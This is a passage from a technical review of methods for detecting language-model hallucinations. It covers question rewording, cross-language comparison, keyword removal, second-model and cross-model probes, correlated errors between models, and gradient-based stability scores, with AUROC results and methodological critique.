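The weight λ is normally 1. If eight of ten reworded questions produce a conflicting answer, the rewording score is 0.8. If the second model also disagrees on the original question and on nine of the ten reworded ones, the total is 0.8 + 1 + 0.9, or 2.7 out of a possible 3.

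Zhang's group tested GPT-3.5 on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college. Half of the tested answers were true and half were false. Resampling answers to the original question gave an AUROC of 0.659 on the primes and 0.561 on the senators. Rewording the question was enough to raise these to 0.994 and 0.997.

The choice of questions limits what these near-perfect scores show. Every number in the first set was prime, so the right answer was always yes, and the right answer about the senators was always no. If rewording made the model more inclined to say yes about primes, the check would score just as well even if the model could not recognise a prime number. Including some composite numbers would have shown whether the model was recognising primes or just saying yes more often.

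Two sets of open-ended questions are a better test of the method. The researchers took 250 examples from each set and labelled GPT-3.5's answers by hand. The second models were Falcon-7B and Guanaco-33B, both open. The table gives AUROCs.

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Reworded questions, same model | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Second model, Falcon-7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
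| Second model, Guanaco-33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rewording and Guanaco-33B combined | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rewording the question added about 0.07 on both sets. Gains were similar for GPT-4, and for Google's PaLM 2 on one of the two sets. The researchers did not score repeated and varying errors separately, so part of the gain may come from errors that additional ordinary samples would also have caught. Most of the benefit came from the first few reworded questions, and the researchers suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

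Rewording a question can't detect a falsehood that the model gives under every wording. In the financial tests by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, most errors were highly consistent across variants of the question. Rewording can also cause false alarms, because a model that answers the original question correctly may answer a reworded version incorrectly. Conflicting answers show that the wording affects the model's output, but they don't show which answer is right.

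### Comparing languages

Translating a question changes it more than paraphrasing does. A model may have learned a fact from English text but not from Chinese text, or may have learned a misconception that is common in only one of the languages. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rowen, a system that uses such differences to decide when a model should search the web. Rowen has ChatGPT write six versions of a question in English, translate each into Chinese, and answer all twelve. A second model, Qwen-Max, also answers the English questions. Rowen then adds the share of ChatGPT's English answers that match their Chinese counterparts to the share of Qwen-Max's answers that match ChatGPT's. If the total is too low, Rowen searches the web and corrects the answer.

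The language score only compares each English answer with its own translation. If three English versions gave the chemist's year of birth as 1912 and three gave 1914, and each Chinese version gave the same year as its English counterpart, all six pairs would match and the score would be perfect. An ordinary consistency check would detect the disagreement among the English versions.

Rowen's best-known results are for the final answers, after a web search, so the gains depend on an outside source. Accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, rose from 61.4 to 75.6 per cent, and the share of TruthfulQA answers judged truthful rose from 47.9 to 59.3 per cent. The figures for the check itself are lower. After careful tuning, the combined language and model score correctly classified 73 per cent of StrategyQA answers and 59 per cent of TruthfulQA answers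 as reliable or not.

If ChatGPT's first answers are about as accurate as its ordinary ones, accepting every StrategyQA answer would be correct about 61 per cent of the time, and rejecting every TruthfulQA answer about 52 per cent of the time. The check would then improve on these baselines by about 12 points on StrategyQA and 7 on TruthfulQA. One would expect a smaller gain on TruthfulQA if many misconceptions exist in both languages, or if a model carries what it learned in one language over to the other.

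### Removing a keyword

Tong and colleagues remove part of the question. Their method targets errors caused by competing associations, in which one clue outweighs the rest. It needs two candidate answers, the one the model chose and an alternative, and tracks the gap between their log-probabilities.

The method first neutralises each keyword in turn, as in the group's experiment on those associations, and records how much the gap changes. It then deletes an influential keyword from the question and repeats the procedure on the remaining keywords. In the question where the model wrongly chose Eric Clapton over Rod Stewart, deleting "Warner Bros. Records" should make the All-Stars clue the main influence and shift the model towards Stewart. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, deleting that clue should leave neither answer clearly favoured, since both men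 recorded for Warner. A classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong learns to distinguish these patterns.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Known facts" means questions whose relevant facts the model could recall when tested separately. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and DROP has questions about passages of text. The two detectors in the middle rows read the model's internal states.

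| Detector | ScientistQA, known facts | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword removal | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Aiersilan-style | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SAPLMA | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.840 | 0.719 | 0.869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |

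Keyword removal did much better than the consistency checks on everything except arithmetic, where an error may arise over many steps rather than from a single clue. It also worked on new subjects, scoring 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings after training only on questions about scientists. The drop from 0.910 to 0.794 on ScientistQA also fits the explanation, because deleting a misleading clue can't bring out a fact the model never learned.

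The method scored highest on TriviaQA, even though the group counted few errors there that came from a distracting context, the kind of error the method is designed to find. The classifier may therefore be using another signal besides the recovery of a suppressed answer, and it's unclear whether that signal would work on other questions.

The method also needs two candidate answers, one of them correct. Each ScientistQA question names both candidates, but for GSM8K and DROP, a language model had to supply the rival answer. If both answers are wrong, a shift between them can't reveal the correct one. The method also requires labelled examples, access to the model's internal representation of words, and many runs per question, though screening the keywords first reduces the number of runs with little loss of accuracy.

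### Asking a second model

Someone who can see only a model's text can ask another model the same question and compare the answers. SAC3 does this with one answer per question. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) instead samples several answers from both models and measures their agreement. The 0.78 limit in the earlier example no longer applies, because the second model's answers come from a different set of probabilities. When the first model gives the same wrong answer every time, the second may give a different one.

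Checking answers with a second model helps less the more often that model makes the same mistakes. Suppose 96 answers have passed a consistency check, of which 90 are right and 6 are wrong. A second model gives the same answer for 85 per cent of the right ones. The table shows what happens if it also repeats 10 or 60 per cent of the errors.

| Errors the second model repeats | Right answers both models give | Errors both models give | Error rate where both agree |
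|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.5 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 76.5 | 3.6 | 4.5% |

The error rate is 6.3 per cent before the second model answers. A second model that repeats few of the first one's errors cuts the rate to about an eighth of that, while one that repeats most of them leaves it at more than two-thirds. In both cases, the comparison also flags 13.5 right answers.

Tan and colleagues object that sampling both models takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question, which is too slow for many uses. They propose a cross-model probe, which needs no new answers. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on its internal states estimates whether the answer is wrong. Another probe does the same for the first model:

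error score = (1 − λ) × estimate from the first model + λ × estimate from the second model

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by trying different values on a separate set of labelled answers. They used Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, or Llama-3.1-70B when checking Qwen2.5-14B itself.

The table averages the AUROCs over four models and two collections of questions.

| Probe | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
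|---|---|---|
| First model only, trained on the same collection | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| With a second model, trained on the same collection | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| First model only, trained on the other collection | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| With a second model, trained on the other collection | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The second model helped most with self-consistent errors, particularly when the probes had been trained on a different collection. That is the more realistic test, since a user's questions usually differ from the training examples. Self-consistent errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones.

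A second model may catch errors because it makes different mistakes, but a larger one may also know more. Tan's group tested several second models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B's own probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors in SciQ.

| Second model | Best λ | Second model's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
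| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

On their own, the small models did slightly worse than the original model's probe, but combining them with it improved its results by 0.01 to 0.02, so they contributed a little that it lacked. The large models did better than the probe on their own, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best weight was 1, which means the final score came entirely from the second model. Most of the benefit of a large second model therefore seems to come from its greater knowledge or ability. Models from the other family had a small advantage at both sizes, but this was tested on only one set of answers and may not hold generally.

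### Whether models share their mistakes

The case for using a second model depends on the disputed claim that self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models. Tan and colleagues make this claim on the evidence that only 9.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors recurred consistently in Llama-3.1-70B.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found far more overlap. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 per cent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively.

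Kim's group found that models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. When a model judged weaker models, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked as correct the wrong answers that it would also have given.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) report a still higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

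These percentages have different denominators. Suppose model A repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions. Model B answers 60 of them correctly and 40 incorrectly, choosing A's answer on 24 of those 40. On 12 of the 24, B gives that answer in every sample. Kim's method counts only the questions that both models got wrong, which gives 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. Tan's method counts all of A's repeated errors and requires B to repeat the same answer, which gives 12 out of 100, or 12 per cent.

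*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a third denominator, the number of cases where at least one model is wrong. If B also makes 20 errors on questions that A gets right, the result for this pair is 24 out of 120, or 20 per cent.

The 87 per cent figure is harder to interpret because Manrique's group does not explain how it was calculated. It may be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If three models fail and two choose the same option, that share is 67 per cent, although only one of the three possible pairs agrees. If only one model fails, the share is always 100 per cent. Such an average would be higher than Kim's measure on the same answers.

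The format of the questions also affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and one of them is often more tempting than the others. Tan's questions had no options, so two models had to produce the same wrong answer independently. Tieman and Markou corrected for the number of options and their appeal, using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match anyway. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and rescaled the results so that 0 meant no more agreement than expected and 1 meant the maximum possible. The averages for groups of model pairs were mostly between 0.09 and 0.17. Models therefore share more errors than the questions alone would produce, but far fewer than the raw percentages suggest.

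Faulty answer keys could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose 20 questions in a test have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two strong models that are each marked wrong on 50 questions may agree on those 20 because both are right. Two weak models that are each marked wrong on 300 questions would also have those 20 among them, but the 20 would barely affect how often they agree. Manrique's group found one flawed question among their ten hardest, along with others that referred to a document the models had not received.

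Tan's figure of 9.6 per cent is the closest to what someone checking a repeated answer needs, because it starts with an error that has already passed the consistency check. It is probably too optimistic, though, because the second model may make an error look true by giving it once, without repeating it in every sample. The figure also comes from a single pair of models of very different sizes. Errors in free text can overlap too, and a recent test found 104 package names that all five models had invented. Nobody has yet published the same measurement for two of the strongest current models, where Kim's results suggest the overlap may be greatest.

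Using more models doesn't remove the problem. On the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 per cent of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average of about 75 per cent, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. Each model also had one vote regardless of its accuracy, which would pull the result below the best model's score even if the models' errors were unrelated.

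Comparing how models write may help in choosing a second model that shares fewer errors with the first. Tieman and Markou measured similarity in writing by compressing models' answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they removed the effect of how often each character appeared, corrected agreement on errors fell from 0.17 for the most similar fifth of model pairs to 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with corrected agreement averaging 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs. The link between similar writing and shared errors was weak for individual pairs, so comparing writing can improve the choice of a second model only slightly.

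### When a second model becomes an outside source

Checking a model's answers with a second model still counts as zero-resource, but it helps mainly when the second model learned something from its training documents that the first did not. When Llama-3.1-70B exposes an error by Qwen2.5-7B, the correct information came from outside the model being tested, although the person checking can't see which document it came from.

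Rewording a question for the same model is still a zero-resource check, since all the information comes from the model itself. A second model of similar size and training adds a little outside knowledge. A much larger model, or one trained for a particular field, is more like an outside source. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a specialised model extra weight in its own field, in effect treating it as an authority. If the second model can search the web, the check is no longer zero-resource in any sense.

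People want a zero-resource check for subjects that no reference text covers, such as an obscure person, but a second model trained on similar web pages probably knows nothing about that person either. Both second models in the SAC3 tests refused to answer many of the senator questions because they lacked the information. On a set containing only false answers, rewording the questions for GPT-3.5 alone caught 97 per cent of them, and adding Guanaco-33B lowered this to 86 per cent.

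Labelled examples are another outside source. The cross-model probe and the keyword method both learn from answers that someone has already checked for accuracy.

### Testing how stable an answer is inside the model

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, propose a method that uses neither a second model nor a trained classifier. They study "stubborn" errors, which a model makes consistently and with high confidence. They hypothesise that a model learns a well-known fact from many different contexts, so small changes inside the model barely affect it. They suggest that a stubborn error comes from memorising a few unusual or misleading examples and is easier to disturb.

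The method measures this with a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's cross-entropy loss on an answer would change if each of its internal weights changed slightly. A program picks out the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and computes the gradient for that name alone, using only the last block of the network. It then adds small random numbers to the model's representation of the question and computes the gradient again. The score combines the two:

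score = length of the first gradient × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

If the random numbers leave the gradient pointing the same way, the cosine is 1 and the score is 0. If the first gradient has a length of 2 and the second points 60 degrees away from it, the cosine is 0.5 and the score is 1. A higher score marks the answer as more suspect.

The method's derivation supports this score only loosely. It assumes that the gradient for the original question is zero, which would make the score zero for every answer. The length of the gradient also tends to shrink as the answer's probability approaches 1, so the score partly measures ordinary confidence. It must also measure something else, because in every test it did better than a confidence score based on token probabilities.

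To isolate errors that the model repeats, Liew's group drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and kept the questions on which the samples largely agreed. The table gives AUROCs on these questions.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.737 |
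| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.612 | 0.602 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.663 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.592 | 0.580 | 0.782 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

The gradient method scored highest in all six cases. Its lead over the better version of semantic entropy was large on SQuAD, but only 0.01 to 0.02 on both TriviaQA sets and on Natural Questions with Llama 3.

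Semantic entropy detected supposedly stubborn errors surprisingly well. Its AUROC reached 0.715 in one case, and the discrete version reached 0.761. If all the samples had meant the same, the AUROC would have been about 0.5, as in Tan's stricter test, so some samples must still have differed in meaning, or the clustering must have separated answers that meant the same. Liew's group did not test the gradient method on errors selected as strictly as Tan's, so how well the method detects fully self-consistent errors remains uncertain.

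The labels add to the uncertainty in these results. An answer counted as right if its BERTScore against the reference answer was high enough, but BERTScore can miss a wrong date. The amount of random noise also mattered more than the researchers suggest. With Llama 2 on the full SQuAD set, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 across noise levels, although they describe the results as varying by less than 2 per cent.

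Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so people who use GPT-6 Astra or Claude through a company's service can't apply the method. It also takes longer than generating an answer, and it works only when the answer contains a name or similar item that a program can pick out. A false explanation or faulty reasoning may contain no such item.

The gradient method may also flag a true but obscure fact that the model memorised from one or two documents, just as it flags a stubborn error. Liew and colleagues consider this caution desirable where mistakes have serious consequences, because the model has learned such facts only weakly. But the method would produce the most false alarms on little-known people and subjects, where readers have the fewest other ways to check the flagged statement.
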